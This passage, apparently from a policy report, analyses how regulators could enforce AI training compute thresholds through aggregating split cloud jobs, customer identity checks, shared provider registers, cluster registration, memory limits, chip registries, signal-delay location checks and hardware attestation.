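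But using 1,070 chips is no longer unusual. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in H100 chips) were in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. The other 12 million are enough for more than 11,000 groups of 1,070. Google and Meta own a large share of the rest, so there are fewer customers than groups, but the speed limit would still flag many companies that have never tried to train a frontier model. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same three-year rule would flag anyone renting 107 chips, which fit in 14 eight-chip servers.

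The limit is also stricter than its purpose requires, because it counts the operations the chips could theoretically perform. At 40% utilisation, 1,070 chips would take seven and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 2,670 chips would take three years. Correcting for utilisation would therefore spare many customers without shortening the three-year delay.

Regulators could also set a milder consequence for computing faster than R. Providers would keep the customer's records and share them with whoever adds up the compute, but an inspection would follow only if the total came close to the threshold. This would preserve the early warning without sending inspectors to thousands of ordinary companies.

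### Choosing the time window

Algorithm 2 checks every interval for which the provider has records, so in practice its time window depends on how long the provider keeps them. EU law has no such window, and the Commission counts a model's compute over its whole lifecycle. An aggregation window limits only what an outsider can check, and the developer still has to report a model even if it took five years to train.

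A longer window brings smaller customers within reach of the threshold:

| Window | Average number of H100s needed to reach 10^26 FLOP, at 40% utilisation | The same for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| 18 months | 5,300 | 530 |
| 3 years | 2,700 | 270 |

A 100-day window would catch a normal frontier run and flag very few other customers. It would miss most successive splits, which can take longer because the customer has to move the work between jobs. An 18-month window matches the longest training time that Seferis and Fist expect, but it would miss a developer who spreads the work over a longer period. If the four jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP lasted two months each and started six months apart, no 18-month window would contain more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A 24-month window would contain all 1.2 × 10^26.

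The longer window would also catch a company that trained an unrelated model of that size every six months, because the two companies' totals would be identical. No choice of window separates them, so an inspector would have to find out whether each job started from the parameters the previous one produced.

The window should move forward day by day, whatever its length. If the total restarted every January, a project that ran from October to March would appear as two smaller ones. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the limit automatically over 18 months but keep the records for at least three years, so that an inspector with other reasons for suspicion can look further back. Providers already record chips and hours for billing, so the extra storage would cost them little.

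The three-year delay protects against some risks better than others. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then by the time a developer finishes a three-year training run, competitors could match its model with a 27th of the compute. That is a severe handicap for a company that wants to lead the market, but it matters less to someone who wants a model for one dangerous task, because an outdated model may still be good enough.

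### Running totals instead of subsets

Algorithm 2 requires the provider to gather "all subsets" of successive jobs. With n jobs that don't overlap, there are 2^n − 1 subsets. Ten jobs have 1,023, and 60 jobs have more than 10^18. A computer checking a billion subsets a second would need over 36 years for the 60 jobs, and would then have to repeat the work for other time intervals.

Nearly all of this checking is unnecessary, because no subset of jobs can use more compute than all of them together. If a customer's flagged jobs within the window total less than 10^26 FLOP, the provider does not need to check any subsets. Heim and colleagues similarly note that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on the size of any single job, even if the provider cannot tell what the jobs were.

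The speed test has a similar shortcut for successive jobs. Their average speed can't be higher than that of the fastest one, so the provider only has to check each job separately. For simultaneous jobs, the provider can compare each pair once, link those that exchange more than D, and add up the speeds in each linked group. Sixty jobs would require 1,770 comparisons. A rule would have to specify whether D applies to each pair or to the whole group, because many small exchanges can add up to a large one.

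*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) describes how a provider could keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the example of four jobs, the total would reach 30% of the threshold after the first job, 60% after the second and 90% after the third. Both warnings would come before the fourth job began, leaving time to ask questions while the developer could still comply.

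The disadvantage of a running total is that it combines everything a customer does. A research institute with 40 independent teams, each using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would reach 10^26 although no team had come near it. Such a customer needs a way to show that it did not train a model above the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre shows that too few unverified chip operations remain for a violation. The operator might let an inspector rerun a sample of its declared jobs, or show that some chips had connections too slow for a large parallel run. If a customer had used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and could show that 5 × 10^25 of this was inference, only 7 × 10^25 would remain, too little to train a model above the threshold.

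Compute accounting suits medium-sized customers best. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, or 200 times the American threshold of 10^26. OpenAI would have to account for more than 99% of that computing to show that it could not have trained a model above the threshold. For a company of that size, a regulator can learn almost nothing about any particular model from the total and has to rely on the company's own reports and on inspections.

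### The five assumptions in 2026

Seferis and Fist state five assumptions behind their method:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the key measurements of each job without invading customers' privacy.
- Providers can carry out KYC checks.
- Providers can report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to train a new frontier model within a reasonable time.

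The first looks weaker than it did, even though ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the total has grown so much that the remaining 29% is very large, at about 4.6 million H100-equivalents if the share applies to the 16 million in operation. Heim and Egan calculate that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 48,000 H100s for 60 days, so the remaining 29% would be enough for more than 90 such runs at once. Many of these chips are probably in clusters too small for such a run, and it is uncertain how many companies could rent out 48,000 together. New providers are also appearing, such as SpaceX, which builds data centres for its own AI models and now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

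The important number for a split run is how many providers can host one piece. A quarter of the run that Heim and Egan describe would take 12,000 chips, and a tenth would take 4,800. Seferis and Fist say that the precise number of providers isn't significant. That is true of the arithmetic, but the number does affect how hard it is to get them all to share records.

The second assumption is sound for rented chips, since providers need most of the measurements to run their business. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence against splitting "collapses" if customers can disguise training as something else. This would be true for a provider that relied only on a classifier, but Algorithm 1's size tests still detect a large job when it is disguised.

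Developers that own their hardware, and so keep their own records, are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of their hardware, used just under half of this. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, which all belong to companies with their own data centres, used the rest.

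That gap may widen. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026. Even a separate provider may not be independent if it has invested heavily in its customer. Heim and colleagues think such partners have strong incentives to agree on false reports, and suggest whistleblower schemes, rules that keep the two companies at arm's length, and direct inspections.

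The third assumption holds only weakly, because providers know who pays them but not always who the payer is acting for. The fourth largely fails. Seferis and Fist acknowledged that providers shared such information only partially, and the four AI statutes in Europe and the United States don't require providers to add up a customer's jobs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan concluded in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that work on KYC schemes and workload monitoring was too slow to keep up with the risk. A year later, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) still classed audits of the compute that cloud providers supply to customers as novel, meaning nobody yet used them to check compliance with export controls.

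The fifth assumption remains realistic for companies competing at the frontier, where falling behind by a few months is already damaging. It is least reliable for a developer with one fixed, dangerous purpose.

### Linking accounts to one customer

Algorithm 2 adds up compute by customer ID. If the customer in the example opened two accounts under unrelated names and ran two jobs on each, the procedure would count two customers with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and clear both on total compute. Measuring the jobs more accurately would not help, because it would not show that the same customer owns both accounts.

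Providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of this, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the record of chips and hours used. A provider can therefore be more confident about how much compute was used than about who used it.

Heim and Egan would find common ownership by requiring customers to name their key personnel and beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately control them. Avellar and Grunewald propose similar checks for high-risk buyers of chips. Sellers would collect the full ownership structure, including shareholdings, subsidiaries and directors, and compare it with sanctions lists and corporate records. Commercial platforms can automate the search, but they may miss a well-hidden owner if their data is incomplete or outdated. The checks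 take place before a sale, and a company's ownership can change afterwards. A provider adding up a customer's compute would therefore have to repeat them while the customer was still accumulating it.

A regulator also has to decide what counts as common ownership. If any shared investor were enough, a provider could have to add Amazon's jobs to those of Anthropic and every other company Amazon has invested in. A test of control is more sensible, because it would group a parent company with its subsidiaries and with shell companies run by the same people, but keep separately managed companies apart.

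The lower the compute threshold, the more customers a provider has to check. Heim and Egan expected a KYC scheme set at 10^26 FLOP to affect very few companies. Financial KYC, by contrast, covers every customer, they say, and cost an estimated $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. Aggregation has to start well below 10^26 FLOP. Seferis and Fist suggest a cut-off of 10^24 FLOP for single jobs. A customer who reaches that level has used about 700,000 chip-hours, worth $3.5 million at the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. Many more companies spend that much, but a thorough identity check would add little to the bill.

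Two independent companies might agree to train one model together, and a search for a common owner would not link them. Traffic between their jobs could reveal the connection, but Algorithm 2 examines one customer at a time and would miss it. Providers could extend the algorithm's third step to look for large exchanges of data between different customers' jobs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a harder case, in which volunteers in many places contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates the work. Each volunteer has a genuine identity and contributes only a small amount of compute. A regulator would have to find the project as a whole, which is feasible if the project recruits in public and much harder if it doesn't.

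### Sharing records between providers

A provider can add up work across its own data centres fairly easily, but not across its competitors'. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one company can spread its work over several others.

Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare lists of customers approaching the threshold. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. A provider would learn that its customer was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, but nothing about its competitors' other customers. The method matches only identical entries, so providers must first agree on how to identify each company. It also works only if providers list customers at a low enough level of use. If a developer splits its work between four providers and each sees 30% of the threshold, lists that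 start at 50% would not include that developer.

With a central register, providers would send their records to a regulator, which would add up each customer's usage. Heim and Egan note that one-way reporting from industry to government could reduce antitrust concerns, since competitors wouldn't exchange information about their customers. Avoiding that exchange matters more now that companies such as SpaceX and Google rent chips to rival developers. The drawback is a government database showing how much compute each AI company uses, which would be valuable to spies and competitors.

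Heim and colleagues mention a more private option, in which providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This rule would help little against splitting, because a provider hosting a quarter of a run has no grounds to suspect anything. Heim and Egan also propose that providers report twice a year how much compute they supply to each region. These reports could reveal a sudden rise in medium-sized jobs from one country, but not who was running them.

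Seferis and Fist propose replacing legal names with customer identifiers to protect privacy. This works with either arrangement as long as every provider uses the same identifier for the same customer, so somebody has to issue the identifiers and keep the list that links them to real companies. Pseudonyms protect small customers better than large ones, because so few companies rent 50,000 chips that the number may identify the customer.

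The following table applies these arrangements to a customer that runs four jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, each at a different provider, and uses its real name throughout.

| Arrangement | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| No sharing | Four customers at 30% of the threshold |
| Matching of customers above 50% | Nothing |
| Matching of customers above 10% | One customer at four providers, with 120% once they add up their figures |
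| Central register | One customer at 120% |
| Two national registers, each covering two providers | One customer at 60% in each country |
| Central register, with each provider choosing its own pseudonyms | Four customers at 30% |
| Central register, with common pseudonyms | One customer at 120% |

The last arrangement seems best. The body that runs the register could issue the pseudonyms, and look up a name only when a total came close to the threshold. Its main weakness is that it would be hard to operate across borders. Seferis and Fist consider international coordination the chief obstacle to their proposal, and even the EU and the United States have struggled to agree on rules for transferring personal data. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report to the government of the allied country where a customer is based, provided the two governments exchange some of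 the information. To add up a customer's jobs, the governments would only need to exchange pseudonyms and totals.

### How many providers a split would need

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run across providers will become impractical as frontier training grows. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times the compute of the previous one. If the threshold is just above what the current generation uses, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Another tenfold increase would raise that number to more than 100. It would be hard to find even ten providers with enough chips, and harder still to keep the arrangement secret.

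This is a good argument about developers at the frontier, but it doesn't cover those just above the threshold. The four jobs in the example total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so splitting them evenly between two providers would keep each share at 6 × 10^25. Better methods also bring the compute needed for older capabilities down into this range. If the requirement fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years, and the number of providers needed would fall from more than ten to two. The argument also assumes that each provider recognises all of a customer's accounts. If one doesn't, splitting work among several accounts with that provider has the same effect as splitting it among several providers.

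Shared records would make the argument much stronger. If a central register recorded every job above 10^24 FLOP, the developer in the example would have to split the work into more than 120 jobs to avoid being recorded, and keep each one below the speed limit too.

### When parallel jobs exchange almost no data

Parallel jobs are easiest to link when they exchange large amounts of data. Seferis and Fist argue that even if a frontier run's traffic were cut a thousandfold, a provider could still detect it, and that the exchanges would come at regular intervals. They add that training jobs don't normally communicate with the outside, so any that do deserve suspicion.

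*Distributed and Decentralised Training* is less confident, because a developer can vary the timing of the exchanges to blur the pattern, and providers that don't share information will find it hard to see both ends of the traffic. Varying the timing makes a regular rhythm harder to detect but doesn't weaken the limit D, which applies to the total volume. A more serious difficulty is that communication between sites has become normal. The same paper reports that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 across several data centres. A provider that treated all outside traffic as suspicious would flag some of the largest legitimate training runs.

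Seferis and Fist identify one case in which their method fails, which is when jobs training parts of the same model exchange almost no data. A developer might, for example, train the components of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have tried this only on models far smaller than frontier models. If it worked at scale, three simultaneous jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would escape the limit on total compute. Algorithm 2 wouldn't add them as successive jobs, because they overlap, or as parallel jobs, because they don't exchange enough data.

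A plain running total would still reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, because it adds up all of a customer's flagged jobs whether or not they communicate. This is a strong reason to prefer a running total to Algorithm 2, despite the extra false alarms. It would not help if the jobs belonged to unlinked customers, or if the components could all be too small to be flagged. Seferis and Fist single out the second case, a hundred jobs of a hundredth the size, as especially hard to detect.

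Their plan for adapting begins with regularly revising the limits. Experts would follow progress in training methods and advise policymakers, and the procedure would stay the same while its numbers changed. If regulators lowered C by a factor of three each year to match better methods, the speed limit would fall with it, from 1,070 chips to about 360 after one year and 120 after two. However, each reduction would put more ordinary customers above the limit.

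In the second part of the plan, government institutes would monitor research on decentralised training, so that regulators learn early if near-zero communication starts to work for large models. If it does, Seferis and Fist expect that hardware attestation may become necessary. Chips could then produce a signed report of what a job had computed, even if that job never communicated with another. They cite an estimate that building this into AI chips and servers would take two to four years. If the research succeeded at the end of 2026, providers might have to wait until 2028 to 2030 for suitable hardware, and many older chips would still be in use. Regulators that want attestation as a fallback would therefore have to ask chipmakers for it before knowing whether it will be needed.

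## Registering clusters and tracking chips

Workload classification and aggregation both rely on records that compute providers keep about their customers. A developer that trains on its own chips, spread over several small sites, may have no provider. A regulator can still look for the hardware by requiring owners to declare any connected group of AI chips above a stated size (cluster registration) and by tracking individual chips after their sale.

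### How distant sites train one model

Low-communication training lets separate sites train copies of one model with only occasional exchanges. If the sites average their copies every H steps instead of after every step, they communicate H times less often.

The copies drift apart while they train separately, which wastes some of the computing. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, pictures two copies descending parallel valleys in a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. Their average may end up on the hill between them. The problem is smaller for larger models.

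Large companies are still researching these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes a method that lets each site work at its own pace, so that a run can continue when some hardware fails and can combine different types of chip.

### Legitimate reasons to spread training out

Large companies spread training across sites mainly because of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* puts the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one site. Spreading training out could also let owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, contribute to a model without handing the data over.

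Pooling may be the only way for Europe to use its existing chips for frontier training. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. The study must use a narrower count than Epoch AI, because its American figure is lower than Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone, so its ratio of about 11 to 1 is more informative than either number. Even on this count, Europe's chips could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days at 40% utilisation, but the individual clusters are too small for such a run.

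Pooling doesn't add chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have around 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, compared with at least 19.4 million in the United States. Pooling helps more with power, because utilities commit more readily to several small sites than to one very large site, and a developer can apply for grid connections in several countries at once. It also spreads the benefits of hosting data centres over more member states, which makes political agreement easier.

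A rule that treated every link between data centres as suspicious would obstruct projects that European governments may want to fund. Registration is milder because a project that pools several data centres could declare them as one cluster.

### How far the method has scaled

The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. According to Rahman, it matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, with substantially fewer training tokens. Covenant-72B is much larger than the models of about 10 billion parameters that start-ups had trained over the internet by 2025. Its training compute was still only about a twentieth of the European threshold, and about 1/140 of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

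Rahman built a simulator from the published experiments and concluded that training spread over many sites too small to register could pass the existing compute thresholds, though it would cost more than training in one place. This conclusion relies on efficiency factors that Rahman mainly fitted to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Under a more cautious assumption about one of these factors, the useful compute of some very large networks falls by about half. The formula that converts lost quality into lost compute comes from models trained with at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman warns that it could overstate or understate the loss.

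The simulator also gives the developer up to 740 days. This limit comes from a formula for the longest training run that makes sense:

longest run in years = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

If a training run lasts too long, a competitor that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. The limit in years is one divided by the sum of the growth rates for computing per dollar, training methods and spending, where each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly factor. In 2026, computing per dollar was growing 1.37-fold a year, training methods were improving threefold and spending on the largest runs was growing 3.5-fold, which gives a limit of 0.37 years, or four and a half months. Rahman gets 740 days by assuming that a treaty has slowed the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year.

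Two other assumptions also favour the developer, namely that it never runs out of good training data and that its sites always finish their work at the same time. Rahman argues that none of this changes the finding, because six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by a wide margin. That may be right, but only if the efficiency estimates hold at 20 to 200 times the compute of any published run. Regulators have good reason to prepare for training on small sites, even if they have less reason to assume that anyone can already train a frontier model that way.

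### What counts as a cluster

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second if its machines were in one data centre and connected by a fast network. Ansari gives the required network speed as 100 gigabits per second, while Rahman gives it as 300, citing the order together with the Commerce Department's proposed rule.

Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A developer with half as many chips would not have had to report its cluster, but could have trained a model above the American threshold in two months. The order's separate duty to report large training runs covered this case, so cluster reports worked mainly as a cross-check on the largest sites.

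*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter definition. Its treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also cover any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and allow these groups to operate only in monitored facilities. Chips would count as a group if they are in the same place, if the machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners have networked them to work together.

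| | Executive Order 14110 | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size above which a cluster counts | 10^20 operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Connection between the chips | One data centre and a fast network | Same place, a network above 25 Gbit/s, or working together |
| Time for one cluster at the limit to perform 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 50 years |
| Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 500 years |

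(The times assume 40% utilisation.)

The words "working together" matter most for split training, because they set no minimum network speed. Two distant sites with a slow link count as a single cluster once they train the same model. Under the treaty, spreading chips across sites would not change a developer's legal duties, but it would make the cluster harder for the regulator to notice. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they can't tell from the building that those chips are training a model with others a thousand kilometres away.

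### A limit on memory

A site has to hold its copy of the model, along with other values that training needs, in the memory attached to its chips. If the model doesn't fit, the developer has to divide it between sites, which must then exchange data far more often. Chips differ in how much memory they have for a given speed, so a rule based only on speed still allows small sites that can hold quite large models.

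Rahman therefore proposes adding a memory limit to Scher and colleagues' definition, which is based only on computing capacity. A cluster would count if it exceeded either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

In the simulator, the memory limit reduces the size of the largest model an unregistered site can hold by about 60%. A developer then needs about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 FLOP costs roughly 50% more. The extra cost alone would not stop a company determined to avoid the rule. The extra sites are a bigger obstacle because each needs premises, purchases and staff, any of which can expose the project. The site and cost estimates rely on the same extrapolations as the rest of the simulator.

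Rahman expects the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to affect few small users, because research workstations with four to eight chips and ordinary eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes stay below it. This is true of H100s but not of newer chips such as those in Nvidia's GB200 systems, which have 192 gigabytes each according to Rahman's own hardware list. Seven of these chips exceed the memory limit, and eight also exceed the limit on speed, so one eight-chip server of that generation would have to register. Rahman also writes in one place that registration starts at 4,000 gigabytes, which contradicts the recommended limit.

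A regulator could raise both limits as chips improve so that single servers stay exempt. However, better training methods make the same hardware more dangerous each year, which is a reason to keep the limits where they are or lower them. Compute thresholds pose the same dilemma, but here it affects university departments and small companies.

### Six countermeasures compared

Rahman rates six ways to prevent or detect hidden training across many sites. The ratings are qualitative judgements and assume that governments have put each measure in place.

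| Countermeasure | Effect against companies and private groups | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
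| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Slower connections would make split training much more expensive, which is why bandwidth caps are rated highly. But the caps would work only if a government held ordinary household connections far below their current speeds. It couldn't restrict only suspects, because there are too many broadband customers to check.

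Traffic monitoring fails for a different reason, which is that most internet traffic is encrypted. An internet company can see how much data moves and where it goes, but not what it contains. Rahman doubts that this is enough to distinguish training from other uses, although he calls for more research. Algorithm 2, the previous section's procedure for adding up jobs, is easier to carry out because a cloud provider compares traffic between jobs it has already flagged on its own machines, whereas an internet company would have to search all its customers' traffic.

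A bandwidth limit makes more sense inside a known data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little data, but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. The approach depends on training needing much more bandwidth than inference, and every improvement in low-communication training narrows that gap.

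The recommended measures reinforce one another. A memory limit forces a developer to use more sites, so the developer has to keep more chips off the registry and involve more employees who could report the project.

### Chip registries

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip. Owners have to report when they acquire a chip, transfer it or take it out of service. A regulator can then add up a company's chips across all its sites, however small. Spreading training over many sites also wastes some computing, so a developer needs more chips than it would in one data centre and has more purchases to hide.

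*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Low-communication training lets many data centres act as one, and a hidden site can be hard to find, but chips pass through a narrow supply chain. A regulator can count them once, at the factory or by inspecting existing sites, and then make sure they stay where their owners declared them.

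A registry can be useful without being complete, but even a small gap leaves a lot of computing uncounted. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each matched an H100, they could support nine simultaneous 60-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Developers can also mix old and new chips in one run, so a company could keep its registered chips below a limit and use unregistered ones for the rest of the computing it needs.

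### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry entry says where a chip should be. To check where it really is, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The true distance is shorter, because signals in cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to respond. Servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look closer. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could have another machine answer from the approved location.

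*Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that introduced the idea, describes satellite positioning as more precise but easier to fake. It also found that a software-only version of location verification looked feasible and relatively cheap.

Tavenner describes a more recent study in which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and several forms of geolocation. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In simulations of more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks did, though the researchers still recommend inspections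 for following up leads.

The checks are too coarse to find a small site on their own. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers around 1,250 square miles, which can easily include a whole city. That is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but an inspector looking for a room with 16 chips would also need an address. Rahman points out that the authorities would also know something was wrong if a large number of chips stopped answering.

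A chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check confirms that a registered chip is where the registry lists it, but a regulator enforcing a compute threshold still has to find out what the chip has been computing.

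### What exists in 2026

Most work on chip tracking aims to stop smuggling, not to enforce compute thresholds. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of showing that nobody has diverted them. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or signal-delay checks. A later version, which Laiba Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

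The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a member of Congress who supports the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software collects readings from the servers, sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, and uses signal delays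 to estimate location. Nvidia hasn't given a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company also hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. If each is equivalent to two H100s, that is slightly more than 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The bill applies to exported chips, and Nvidia's requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, so neither would reveal a developer that trained on its own hardware in California or New York. For compute thresholds, they would be useful mainly as a large-scale test of the technology.

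### Time-limited licences and signed reports

With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, which an authority has to renew regularly. A chip that disappears from the registry stops working when its licence runs out, even if nobody finds it. Ansari describes a metered version in which each chip has an allowance of operations that runs down as it computes. Because each chip would count its own operations, this would work the same way in one large data centre as in a hundred small ones.

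Another proposal restricts fast communication to a fixed set of chips that the authority has approved. Rahman expects this to block the exchanges needed to split training across sites. That seems doubtful if the proposal restricts only fast links, since low-communication training is designed to work without them.

Nobody has built licensing or metering that is secure enough for regulation. Ansari describes three designs. The first would place thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, and the second would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to oversee it. The third would adapt the counters that H100s already contain. It is the cheapest but the weakest, because engineers designed those counters for finding faults and the chip's own control software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough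 chips have the feature. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 on that estimate.

Hardware attestation is further along, at least in its simplest form. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, the chip uses it to sign a report about itself, and an outsider checks the signature with a matching public key. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Nvidia's software can use this method to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The software does this for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

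Such a report identifies the chip but doesn't show whether it spent the last month training a model or answering questions. To show that, the chip would have to keep a record of its work that its owner could not alter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think such records could eventually give outsiders the clearest view of how chips are used, but they list unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including one side's distrust of the manufacturers.

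### Chips already sold

Manufacturers can't add most of these features to chips that lack the necessary firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Rahman expects this gap to last as long as the current chips remain useful. As companies install newer chips, the current ones will make up a smaller share of the world's computing power but will still provide a large amount. If the total doubled every year, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would make up an eighth of it three years later, but they would still be enough for more than 300 simultaneous 60-day runs of 10^26 FLOP.

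Regulators can narrow the gap by adding equipment around old chips. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that intercept the data moving between chips, or sensors that measure the chips' power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that sits beside a chip and can save copies of its memory or control which other chips it talks to. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

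All of this equipment requires the owner's cooperation or an inspector's visit, so it works only for chips whose location the regulator already knows. Registering existing chips is therefore more urgent. It needs no new technology, and delay gives them more time to change hands.

### Explaining all of a cluster's work

After finding a cluster, a regulator still has to rule out an undeclared training run on it. Baker and colleagues propose using compute accounting, the method described earlier, to show that declared jobs make up all of the cluster's work.

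Inspectors rerun a sample of these jobs on a separate computer that both sides trust. Sensors such as power meters give an independent estimate of how much the chips have computed in total, and the verified jobs have to account for nearly all of it.

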